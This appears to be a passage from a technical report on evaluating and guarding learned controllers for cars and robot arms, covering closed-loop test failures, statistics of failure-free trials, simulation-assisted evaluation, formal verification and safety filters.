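The safety driver recorded four trips totalling 38 minutes on nearby roads. Three of them supplied 2,667 training samples, two per second. The team held out the fourth trip for scoring because it included streets the others did not cover. They then trained LTF to copy the driver's path and repeated the training with three random seeds.

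On the held-out trip, the average displacement error fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88 metres. The improvement was statistically clear for all three seeds, including at places more than 30 metres from any training position. The error also fell on turns, although chance could explain this for one seed.

The fine-tuned network passed two further checks. It reacted about a third less than before to darkened or compressed images, which suggested that it had become more robust. It reacted as strongly as before to a blank image, so it had not learned to ignore the cameras.

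On the road, the fine-tuned network drifted steadily to the right along the straight, and the safety driver had to take over at the start of the turn on both trips. Its plans were only slightly older than the original network's, so latency does not explain the change. The driver didn't know which version was running. If both versions were equally reliable, the chance that the two failures in these seven trips would both happen with the fine-tuned network would be 1 in 21.

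Huang and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is a small sideways bias that barely changes the average error. Suppose a 16-metre plan is typically 80 centimetres too short or too long, and also points one degree to the right. The sideways error averages about 16 centimetres, but because it is at right angles to the larger error, the total rises only from 80 to about 82 centimetres. If fine-tuning also reduced the error along the road, the score would still improve. But a van that kept heading one degree to the right would be more than a metre off course by the end of the 65-metre straight.

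The usual shortage of recoveries in recordings of ordinary driving could have contributed too.

The experiment clearly shows that a controller can score well on held-out data and then fail in closed loop. It involved only one network, one short route and two failed trips, so it cannot show how often fine-tuning has this effect. The LTF and DriveVLA-W0 trips together covered just 2.7 kilometres, and even a controller that succeeds on five trips out of five could still have a high failure rate.

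### Delay and a moved camera

For arms, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested delay together with changes in camera angle, though in simulation with emulated delay rather than on hardware. They used π0.5, the vision-language-action model introduced earlier, on ten tabletop tasks that involved putting a bowl on a plate. They ran the same 200 starting situations under every combination of five delays and four camera angles, for a total of 4,000 episodes.

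The simulator paused while π0.5 computed, so the software emulated a delay of 400 milliseconds by giving π0.5 an observation from eight steps earlier and skipping the part of each action chunk that was already out of date. A run counted as a safety violation if the robot moved an object more than 2 centimetres when it should have left it alone, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons.

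| Camera position | Violations, no delay | Violations, 400 ms delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% | 3.5 points |
| Rotated by 60° around the workspace | 21.5% | 58.5% | 37 points |

To measure how much worse the combination is than the two changes added together, let $R(E,C)$ be the violation rate with camera shift $E$ and delay $C$, where 0 means no change. The interaction is

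$$I=R(E,C)-R(E,0)-R(0,C)+R(0,0).$$

The interaction between the two effects is $58.5-21.5-8.0+4.5=33.5$ percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 25 to 43. It would be zero if the effects were additive.

Two errors that are harmless separately can cause a collision when together they exceed the safety margin. Suppose a gripper normally passes 10 centimetres from a glass, but a shifted camera moves its path 6 centimetres closer and a delay moves it another 6. Either error alone leaves a gap of 4 centimetres, but together they make the gripper knock the glass over. In one of the simulated episodes, each change alone was harmless, but with both, the arm knocked a second bowl 19 centimetres and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

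A 60-degree shift is much larger than an accidental knock would usually cause. But the interaction was also large at 45 degrees (26 points), and at 60 degrees even a 200-millisecond delay produced an interaction of 16.5 points. Such delays are realistic, since π0.5 takes about 220 milliseconds per chunk on an ordinary consumer graphics processor. An engineer who tested camera shifts and delays separately would miss most of the risk.

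The effect of delay also depends on how the arm uses the network's output. Zhou (2026), in *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training*, studied simulated arms whose networks output movements, such as "5 centimetres to the right". If the hand has already moved 2 centimetres to the right since the image was taken, adding the full 5 centimetres to its current position makes it overshoot by 2.

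With a 200-millisecond delay, this method reduced the success rate of the network OpenVLA-OFT from about 98 percent to 44 percent. Measuring the movement from the hand's position in the old image raised the success rate to about 95 percent. The same correction did not improve the success rate of another network, SmolVLA, which stayed at 20 percent.

Zhou also measured contact force in simulation. When the arm kept pushing a drawer or door that had already closed, the peak force on the backstop was 453 newtons. Pulling the arm's target position back as soon as the software detected closure reduced the peak to 184 newtons. Confirming these figures would require a real arm with a force sensor.

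### Eleven minutes on a real arm

*VeloLoop* (Adith, 2026) measured delay on a real six-jointed arm. Adith trained the controller on about 1,050 teleoperated demonstrations, then ran it for 11 minutes without a restart. The arm had to pick up a yellow block and put it in a box, and a person returned the block after each success.

The controller took a median of 35 milliseconds to compute a 48-step chunk, and 95 percent of chunks took no more than 44 milliseconds. The arm requested a new chunk while it still had 16 steps left, or about half a second of movement, so it rarely had to wait. The oldest image used to compute a new chunk was typically 23 milliseconds old.

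In 25 grasp attempts, the gripper missed the block eight times and let it slip three times. It brought the block to the box in the other 14, although the test had no way to distinguish a block inside the box from one on the rim. The most common failure was closing the gripper in the wrong place, and the controller was fast, so delay was not the main problem in this session.

The arm also had two stop rules. It held its position if a camera image was more than 200 milliseconds old, and it paused if its joints fell too far behind the plan. It held still for only 15 of 19,740 control steps, about half a second, so the session hardly tested these rules. At a hand speed of 0.5 metres per second, the arm could move 10 centimetres before an image became old enough to trigger a hold, and it would then need more distance to slow down.

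A complete stop test would measure that whole distance at several speeds and loads. Adith ran the motors at half speed and did not measure contact force. Jauhri and colleagues used a breakaway door handle, a cruder check on force because it could not show how close the handle came to breaking in the attempts where it held.

### What short, supervised tests leave out

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 kilometres is very unlikely to appear in 2.7 kilometres of driving. Engineers can stage some dangerous events on a track, but only those they have thought of. When the safety driver takes over, nobody knows whether the van would have hit something or recovered. A cautious driver takes over sooner, and will therefore record more failures than a relaxed one.

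Other people are hard to include in these tests. A vehicle-in-the-loop test can insert a simulated child who runs into the road, but the child's movements come from the engineers' model. Real people respond to the machine and may change their behaviour as they get used to it. A worker who has watched an arm stop reliably for months may start reaching into its workspace sooner than they did at first.

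Long use changes the machine too. Camera mounts loosen, lenses get dirty, and joints develop play. Dust in a cooling fan can make a processor overheat and slow down, which increases latency. These changes are unlikely to appear in an 11-minute session or a few trips along an access road. After a year of work, a robot may have both a shifted camera and a slower computer. In Liu and Thapa Magar's simulation, that combination caused far more violations than either change alone.

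## How many physical trials a safety claim needs

In the tests described so far, the driving network LTF completed all five of its trips, and the wheeled robot running DexDICE reached its goal in all ten attempts. These perfect scores rule out only very unreliable controllers, because a controller that fails fairly often can still pass a few trials in a row.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the others. It gets through one trial without failing with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

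$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

A controller with a failure rate above the bound would produce $n$ clean trials less than one time in 20, so engineers can rule out such rates at 95 percent confidence. The probability that the true rate is below the bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how common reliable controllers were to begin with.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. This gives a shortcut:

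$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The shortcut is too inaccurate for five trials, but the exact formula gives $p=0.45$. Five successes in five trials therefore support only the claim that the success rate is above about 55 percent, and ten successes in ten trials support a claim of above 74 percent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
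| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If an arm needs one minute per attempt, including the time to reset the scene, 29,956 attempts take about 500 hours.

Good controllers often fail such a test. A controller that fails on average once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 100 allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Developers can allow for one failure by planning 473 trials, but they have to decide this before they start.

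### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US average. The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their starting figure as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial,

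$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09/10^8}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

The US road-safety agency NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026 alone, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles, because matching safer human driving takes more evidence.

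These distances assume that nobody dies. At the 2025 rate, a single death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles. Showing that a controller is 20 percent safer than the average would take roughly six billion miles. Over that distance, traffic at the 2025 rate would produce about 66 deaths and the safer controller about 53, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to RAND's figure, but it drove those miles in service. Before release, developers can measure more frequent events instead. For an event that happens once every 100,000 miles, 300,000 miles without one are enough. Developers then have to assume that a controller with fewer minor crashes also causes fewer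 deaths.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula requires independent trials, an unchanged controller, and test conditions drawn from those of use.

Repeating the same situation adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. Suppose engineers run 300 trials, ten from each of 30 starting positions. If the controller always does the same thing from the same position, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. More generally, with $m$ attempts per position and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes at the same position, the effective number of trials is about

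$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent trials. If no trial fails, the engineers can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, so they should vary the starting positions as much as possible.

Retraining the controller restarts the trial count. If developers run 200 failure-free trials, fine-tune the network and run another 100, only the last 100 apply directly to the new weights, and they support an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate.

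Choosing among many versions of a controller causes a similar problem. A controller that fails in 10 percent of trials has about a 5 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. If developers test 20 such controllers 29 times each, the chance that at least one has no failures is 62 percent, so they need to run new trials of the controller they choose.

The bound can be wrong by any amount if the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. Suppose a car never fails on dry roads but fails on 20 percent of trips in rain, and one trip in ten is rainy. Its overall failure rate is 2 percent. After 299 dry trips without a failure, the formula would give a bound of 1 percent, and more dry trips would push the bound further below the true rate.

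### Counting violations

To support a safety claim, testers should count safety violations, whether or not the controller finishes the task. Suppose an arm makes 100 attempts with no violations, but in 20 of them it never leaves its resting position. Across all 100 attempts, the bound on violations is 3 percent per attempt. But the 20 idle attempts provide no evidence about how the arm handles objects. Based on the other 80, the bound is 3.7 percent per attempt in which the arm moves.

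Engineers can count any breach, such as a collision or excessive force, as a failure, so that one bound covers all of them. They can also count poor performance as a failure. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) fail a simulated run if the controller breaks a safety limit or scores below a set level. If a run fails, they retrain the controller and verify it again on newly sampled runs. Their controllers learned in simulation, but the same statistics would apply to a controller trained on recordings.

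### Bounds for new surroundings

It is hard to guess which new conditions will make a controller perform worse. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) changed the colours in five simulated tasks. One controller did much worse with a lime-green can and a beige floor, while another still performed well with a blue cube.

A real arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts when another red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when the other objects were not red. At 95 percent confidence, these results support a success rate above 3.5 percent in the first setting and above 64.1 percent in the second. A user who needs a 60 percent success rate could accept the second setting but not the first. Neither bound applies to a third setting, which would need its own trials.

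The usual lower bound after $k$ successes is the success rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a 5 percent chance. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter version:

1. Before testing, choose the number of trials and a rule for drawing the starting conditions.
2. Run the trials and count the successes, $k$.
3. Draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1.
4. Find the success rate at which

$$P(\text{more than }k\text{ successes})+(1-U)\,P(\text{exactly }k\text{ successes})=0.05.$$

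Setting $U=0$ gives the usual bound, and any other value gives a higher one. The gain is largest when there are few trials. After five successes in five trials, for example, the bound is 55 percent with $U=0$ and 63 percent with $U=0.5$. Vincent and colleagues don't express the gain as a percentage of trials saved.

Two engineers with identical results can therefore report different bounds. In the five-trial example, a draw of 0.95 or more gives a bound of 100 percent. Over many tests the method is still wrong at most 5 percent of the time, but a safety case for one controller may depend on a single draw, so the usual bound is easier to defend there.

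Vincent and colleagues also give bounds for measurements such as a continuous score. A simple version for contact force subtracts $\sqrt{-\ln 0.05/(2n)}$ from the observed share of trials below a force limit. For 50 trials this is 17 percentage points, so if 45 of them stayed below 100 newtons, the true share is at least 73 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The same margin holds for every force limit at once, so engineers can choose the limit after seeing the data. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter version.

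### Toyota's comparison of arm controllers

A test that shows a new controller is better than an old one is not enough to certify the new one, because both may still be unsafe.

Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is an unusually large and careful test of whether a controller learns a task better if it has first learned many others. The team trained some controllers from scratch on one task. They pretrained others on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned most of these on a single task. All learned by behaviour cloning.

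The team ran about 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots, with 50 for each combination of task, controller and test condition. Several precautions made the comparison fair:

- For each starting arrangement of objects, the team ran every controller once, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement. Gradual changes in lighting therefore affected all the controllers about equally.
- The person running the trial did not know which controller was active.
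- A screen overlaid the desired starting scene on the live camera image, so the person could put the objects back in the same places.
- The person answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other people later rechecked about 27 percent of the trials, including some from earlier rounds.

Across all the tasks, the fine-tuned controllers did better than those trained from scratch. On one task, setting a breakfast table, a controller fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations outperformed one trained from scratch on all of them. But many of the effects were detectable only because the samples were so large, and the Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

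The study was designed to compare controllers, not to certify one. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50 percent, where differences between controllers are easiest to see. Even if a controller succeeded in all 50 trials, its failure rate could be as high as 5.8 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence bound).

Scoring errors would also matter more in a certification test. The recheck's verdict on success differed from the original in 2.3 percent of trials. That hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 40 and 60 percent, but it is more than twice a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100. A certification test would need automatic measurements or several independent reviewers for each trial.

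To compare training methods, the team would ideally have trained each controller several times, because luck in training affects the result, but they note that this would have been very expensive. Someone certifying a single frozen network doesn't need to repeat the training, since only that network will go into service.

### Stopping a comparison early

If one controller is clearly better, 50 trials of each may be more than necessary. But engineers can't repeat an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stop when it shows a difference. Each test is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, so the risk of a false conclusion rises above the intended 5 percent.

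In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) solve this with a test called STEP. Before the trials begin, software calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping after one trial of each controller, after two, and so on up to a maximum. It spreads the 5 percent risk evenly over these steps.

In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding controller ran 50 trials each and succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of them. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each. In another, two controllers ran 100 trials each of putting a carrot on a plate and succeeded in 68 and 76 percent, and STEP did not detect a difference.

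Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended early stopping to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. Each trial receives a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed:

1. Start with an evidence score of $X=1$ and choose an acceptable risk of error, such as $\alpha=0.05$.
2. Run one trial of the old controller, with score $r_0$, and one of the new, with score $r_1$.
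3. Multiply $X$ by $1+\xi(r_1-r_0)$. The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair of trials counts, and the software chooses it from earlier trials only.
4. Stop and conclude that the new controller is better if $X$ reaches $1/\alpha=20$. Otherwise, continue up to a fixed maximum.

With $\xi=0.5$, a pair in which only the new controller succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins for the new controller without a loss bring $X$ to about 26, which is past the threshold of 20 and ends the test. If the new controller is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

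The table shows how many trials each method would have needed to compare two controllers on ten of Toyota's tasks. If a comparison was undecided, the table counts all the trials planned for it.

| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on real arms | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE would have saved 70 percent of the simulated trials and 43 percent of the real ones. Most of the gain over STEP comes from partial credit, since an older sequential method that also gave partial credit needed only 260 real trials. However, a controller that completes more steps but spills more would win this comparison unless the score counts violations such as spills.

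Stopping a test early can't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to certify a controller. A controller with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has a more than 5 percent chance of completing any run shorter than 299 trials without a failure. Stopping early can save time only when the controller has already failed too often to pass.

### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated trials can replace some real ones if engineers use real trials to measure the simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method called SureSim, which corrects simulated results much as Sim2Val does:

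1. Draw many situations from those expected in use and recreate each in simulation.
2. Run the controller in all the simulated situations and record the scores.
3. Choose some of the situations at random, run the real robot in them and record the scores.
4. Correct the average over all the simulations by the average difference between the real scores and the matching simulated ones.

If the robot scores 0.60 on average in the real trials and 0.70 in the matching simulations, and the average over all simulations is 0.75, the estimate is 0.65. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid even for small numbers of trials.

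Badithela and colleagues tested a controller that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. They gave it about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and averaged five real attempts for each. To simulate a smaller test, they repeatedly picked 60 of these objects at random. Adding 700 simulated objects to the 60 real ones reduced the average width of the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Matching that width with real trials alone would have required over 25 percent more real objects.

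For a version of the vision-language-action model π0, simulations reduced the number of physical trials needed by over 20 percent when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. With other starting positions, the correlation was about zero and the simulations did not reduce the number of trials. The method also assumes that all the situations come from the same distribution, but the extra simulated objects came from libraries of 3D models and only approximated the real collection.

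The savings apply to average scores but not to rare failures. Suppose the simulator and the real robot agree in all 60 paired trials, and neither shows a violation. By the same $3/n$ rule, the simulator could still miss a real violation in up to 5 percent of cases, and running more simulations would not lower that figure.

### Sampling rare events

Engineers can also make rare failures more common in the tests and then correct for having done so. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the risk-assurance company, describes three steps:

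1. Find the conditions where failures are likely. A statistical model predicts where safe behaviour ends, and the software tests near that boundary to improve the prediction.
2. Draw a share $\alpha$ of the test situations from a distribution $h(x)$ that favours those conditions, and the rest from the normal distribution $p(x)$.
3. Weight each failure by how much more or less common its situation is in normal use than in the tests.

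The estimated failure rate is then

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{\alpha\,h(x_i)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x_i)}\,F_i ,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car follows another too closely in 1 out of 1,000 situations. The controller fails in 10 percent of these situations and never in others, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 tests to produce 50 failures. If half the tests come from the risky situations, 1,000 tests produce about 50 failures. Risky situations are then about 500 times as common in the tests as in normal driving, so each failure has a weight of about 1/500, or 0.002. This gives the correct failure rate of $50\times0.002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000.

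This example is idealised because the engineers know exactly where the failures are. DNV reports lower variance and tighter bounds than ordinary sampling for a car-following system and a drone, but does not say how many tests this saved. If the search misses a dangerous region, the tests drawn from normal conditions can still find it, but no faster than ordinary testing would.

The method works best in simulation, where failures are harmless, but the results then depend on the simulator's accuracy. On a test track, engineers can stage hard braking with a soft dummy car. In either case, they need to know how often the risky situations occur in real use. If drivers follow too closely twice as often as the engineers assumed, the real failure rate is twice the estimate, however many tests they run.

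## Guards that run beside a frozen controller

A few hundred trials before release can't reveal very rare failures. Developers can also try to prove mathematically that the network never gives a harmful output, but such proofs currently succeed only for small networks with a few measured inputs. Another option is to install guards, which check the network's commands or paths while the machine works. A guard can work with a network of any size because it doesn't analyse how the network produced its output.

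### Proving a property of a network

Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every input in a given range. Consider a toy steering network whose input $x$ is the car's position in its lane, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. It has two neurons:

$$n_1=\max(0,\,x+1),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\,x),\qquad \text{steering}=n_1-n_2\text{ degrees}.$$

For $x$ between −1 and 1, $n_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $n_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The steering angle must therefore lie between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$ degrees.

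This range is correct but too wide. It combines $n_1=2$, which requires $x=1$, with $n_2=0$, which requires $x\le 0$. The actual output always lies between 0 and 1 degree. An engineer could not use this calculation to prove that the angle never exceeds 1.5 degrees, although the claim is true.

Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. On the left half, $n_2=0$ and the output is $x+1$, which lies between 0 and 1. On the right half, both neurons are active and the output is $(x+1)-x=1$. This works because the calculation keeps each neuron's formula in $x$, not just its range. In a large network, many neurons can switch on or off within the input range, and each one can double the number of cases.

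The best tools combine linear formulas like these with repeated splitting, and run many cases in parallel on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that broke it. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a safety case that uses such a proof also needs evidence that the tool is reliable.

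### Following the loop over time

Engineers use reachability analysis to prove that a car stays in its lane, which a limit on the steering angle can't do. They start with a range of possible states, calculate the range of commands the network could give, and use a model of the machine to find every state it could reach next. They repeat this for each time step and check that no reachable state is unsafe.

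The bounds can grow quickly. Suppose a machine is up to 1 centimetre off its path, and the controller removes half the deviation at each step. After ten steps, the deviation is at most 0.001 centimetres. But if the analysis treats the deviation and the correction as separate ranges, it has to allow for a 1-centimetre deviation with a half-centimetre correction in the wrong direction. The bound then grows by half at every step and reaches 58 centimetres after ten.

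Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, limit this growth by tracking how later states depend on the starting state and splitting the range where the bounds are too loose. Their tool, CLIPPER, handled 10 of 12 standard problems, with up to 12 state variables and 50 steps. It proved the required property in six. In the other four the property was false, so CLIPPER only calculated the reachable states. Akinwande and colleagues say current tools can't handle the network sizes and dynamics found in real autonomous systems.

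The controllers in the latest closed-loop competition are small. The largest with a stated size have about 500 neurons (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In one test problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another that suddenly slows down. The network receives five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and their relative speed. The tool CORA took about three seconds to prove that the car would keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof covers only starting speeds between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, so other starting speeds would need further proofs.

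CORA proved that one controller trained by behaviour cloning keeps a pendulum within its limits, but it found a run in which a cloned aeroplane controller broke its limits. The way a network is trained can also make it easier to verify. CORA was used on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning for a robot that had to avoid an obstacle. It needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on ranges of states instead of single states.

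### Why camera images are out of reach

Tools can analyse much larger networks if the question is narrow enough. One network in the VNN-COMP tests has 138 million weights and takes images made up of about 150,000 numbers. The tools have to determine whether limited changes to the pixels of one image could change the network's classification. In another set of problems, they have to determine whether an indoor robot would still recognise an object after a camera movement smaller than wiping the lens would cause, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

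A proof about driving would have to cover every image the camera could record, including every view of a pedestrian at dusk. Nobody has a formula for that set. The set of all combinations of pixel values would include the real images, but most of the others would be noise, and the network would almost certainly do something unsafe for some of them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists as open problems scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express.

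To verify a controller that relies on a camera, researchers can replace the camera with a second network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP problem, where the controller steers a taxiing aircraft, the combined network has only four inputs for a tool to analyse: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. But the proof then covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a puddle reflecting the sun if the generator never draws one.

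### A filter on the commands

Engineers can prove something about a small component that checks a large camera-based network's commands, because they can't prove enough about the network itself. A safety filter passes on safe commands and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command.

One common design uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

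$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -k\,h ,$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there. This holds only if the machine behaves as the model predicts and an allowed command always exists.

For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the speed and $b$ the hardest braking available. To stop with 2 metres to spare, the car needs $h\ge 0$, where

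$$h=d-2-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The last term is the braking distance. With acceleration $u$, which is negative when the car brakes, the gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the braking distance changes at rate $vu/b$. The barrier condition then becomes

$$-v-\frac{vu}{b}\ge -kh\quad\Rightarrow\quad u\le b\left(\frac{kh}{v}-1\right).$$

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with $b=6$ metres per second squared and $k=1$ per second, the limits are:

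| Gap to obstacle | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 29.25 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| 35.75 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 9.25 m | −2.3 m/s² |
| 20.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the network wants to hold its speed, the filter does nothing until the gap falls below 35.75 metres, then brakes harder as needed.

The calculation depends on $b$. Suppose the obstacle first comes into view at 20.75 metres and the road is wet, so the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. The filter brakes fully, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h, and any delay in braking uses up more of the gap.

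*ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) describes a filter for a ground robot that could not brake. The robot moved at a constant 1 metre per second and had a minimum turning radius of 2 metres, so it had to start turning well before it reached an obstacle. The filter takes the distance to the nearest observed obstacle and subtracts a neural network's estimate of the room needed to turn. This estimate can't be negative, so the filter never treats a position inside an observed obstacle as safe. But if it is too low, the filter may accept a position from which the robot can't turn away in time.

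The network learned from 2,500 maps of a simulated warehouse. On the real robot, the filter checked commands 200 times a second. Each method was tested in ten runs among randomly placed obstacles.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simple planner (SDF-MPC) | 20% |
| Planner with a built-in barrier condition (DCBF-MPC) | 40% |
| Planner with a learned safety limit (NTC-MPC) | 70% |
| ORN-CBF filter | 100% |
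| ON-CBF, a simpler version of the filter | 100% |

The filters clearly did better than the simple planner, but their advantage over NTC-MPC is less certain. If NTC-MPC and ORN-CBF were equally reliable, there would still be about a 1 in 10 chance of all three failures in their 20 runs occurring with NTC-MPC. In some runs, sensor noise and errors in the robot model caused $h$ to drop slightly below zero, but a small buffer zone prevented a collision.

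Derajić and colleagues used only stationary obstacles and left out objects that suddenly appear from behind something else. The numerical method that supplied the training values usually works with no more than six state variables. A six-jointed arm has 12, a position and a speed for each joint.

The filter was tested with conventional planners, not cloned controllers. It needs only the controller's command, so it could also check a cloned controller. However, its corrections may take the machine into situations missing from the recordings. For example, if the filter stops a car behind an obstacle, a network with the inertia problem might not drive off again once the road is clear.

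### When no command is safe

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of the same car, $h$ is −5.75 metres. The formula requires braking at 8.3 metres per second squared, but the car can manage only 6. A filter that selects the closest safe command then has none to select, so its designers must decide in advance what it should do in that case.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one filter to handle both cases. A network estimates the worst harm $Q(s,a)$ that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$, where a positive value means a violation. The filter learns to choose an action that minimises

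$$\lVert a-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\;Q(s,a)+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the filter avoids harm. If some action is safe, the filter makes a small change to the proposed one. If none is, a large $\lambda$ leads it toward the least harmful. In the pedestrian example, that could mean braking fully, which reduces the impact speed from 15 to about 6.7 metres per second.

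In simulation, a humanoid robot using this filter responded to a hard push by giving up its balance and falling away from a person. In a walking test, it had a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the reward it earned without the filter. Zhang and colleagues call the harm estimate practical, not a formal certificate. They also trained the walking controller by reinforcement learning with the filter in place, so it could adapt to the filter's corrections. A controller trained only on recordings has not been trained with such corrections.

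### Fixed limits on commands

The simplest guard limits the controller's commands regardless of what the cameras show. On a car, it may limit acceleration, braking, steering angle and how fast that angle changes. On an arm, it may limit speed, joint torque and contact force. Engineers can check these rules thoroughly because the code is short and uses only a few reliable measurements.

comma.ai's driver-assistance software openpilot uses such limits. Separate safety code checks the commands on their way to the car and blocks those that exceed the limits. The purpose is to stop the car from changing course or speed too abruptly for the driver to react. The driver can also take back control at any time by pressing the brake.

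A command within the limits can still be wrong. Suppose a car has 90 centimetres of free space on each side in its lane, and the limit on sideways acceleration is 3 metres per second squared. The car can leave the lane in about 0.8 seconds without breaking the limit. A stricter limit gives the driver more time to react but also makes it harder to swerve around a child.

Braking limits involve a similar compromise. A limit of 3.5 metres per second squared makes needless braking less dangerous for the traffic behind. But a car held to that limit takes 129 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, compared with 64 metres at 7 metres per second squared. A designer can allow harder braking when an independent sensor confirms an obstacle, but then the guard depends on perception again.

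When an arm's joint torque is limited, the force it can apply still depends on the distance from the joint. A joint limited to 10 newton-metres can push with 20 newtons half a metre away, but with 100 newtons 10 centimetres away, so a worker's hand trapped close to the joint could experience five times the force. Even 20 newtons is enough to knock over a bottle, so many of the violations in *SafeVLA-Bench* can happen despite a force limit.

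### Choosing between two driving systems

A car can also carry a complete conventional driving system alongside the network. In the design that NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described for the Alpamayo driving models at a summit in Japan in September 2026, a conventional system and a reasoning system each produce a path, and a separate component, called an arbiter, evaluates both and selects one in real time (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion weights, which developers compress to about 2 billion for use in a car. A partner at PwC Consulting said at the same summit that most developers now combine rules for safety limits with a learned system that judges the situation.

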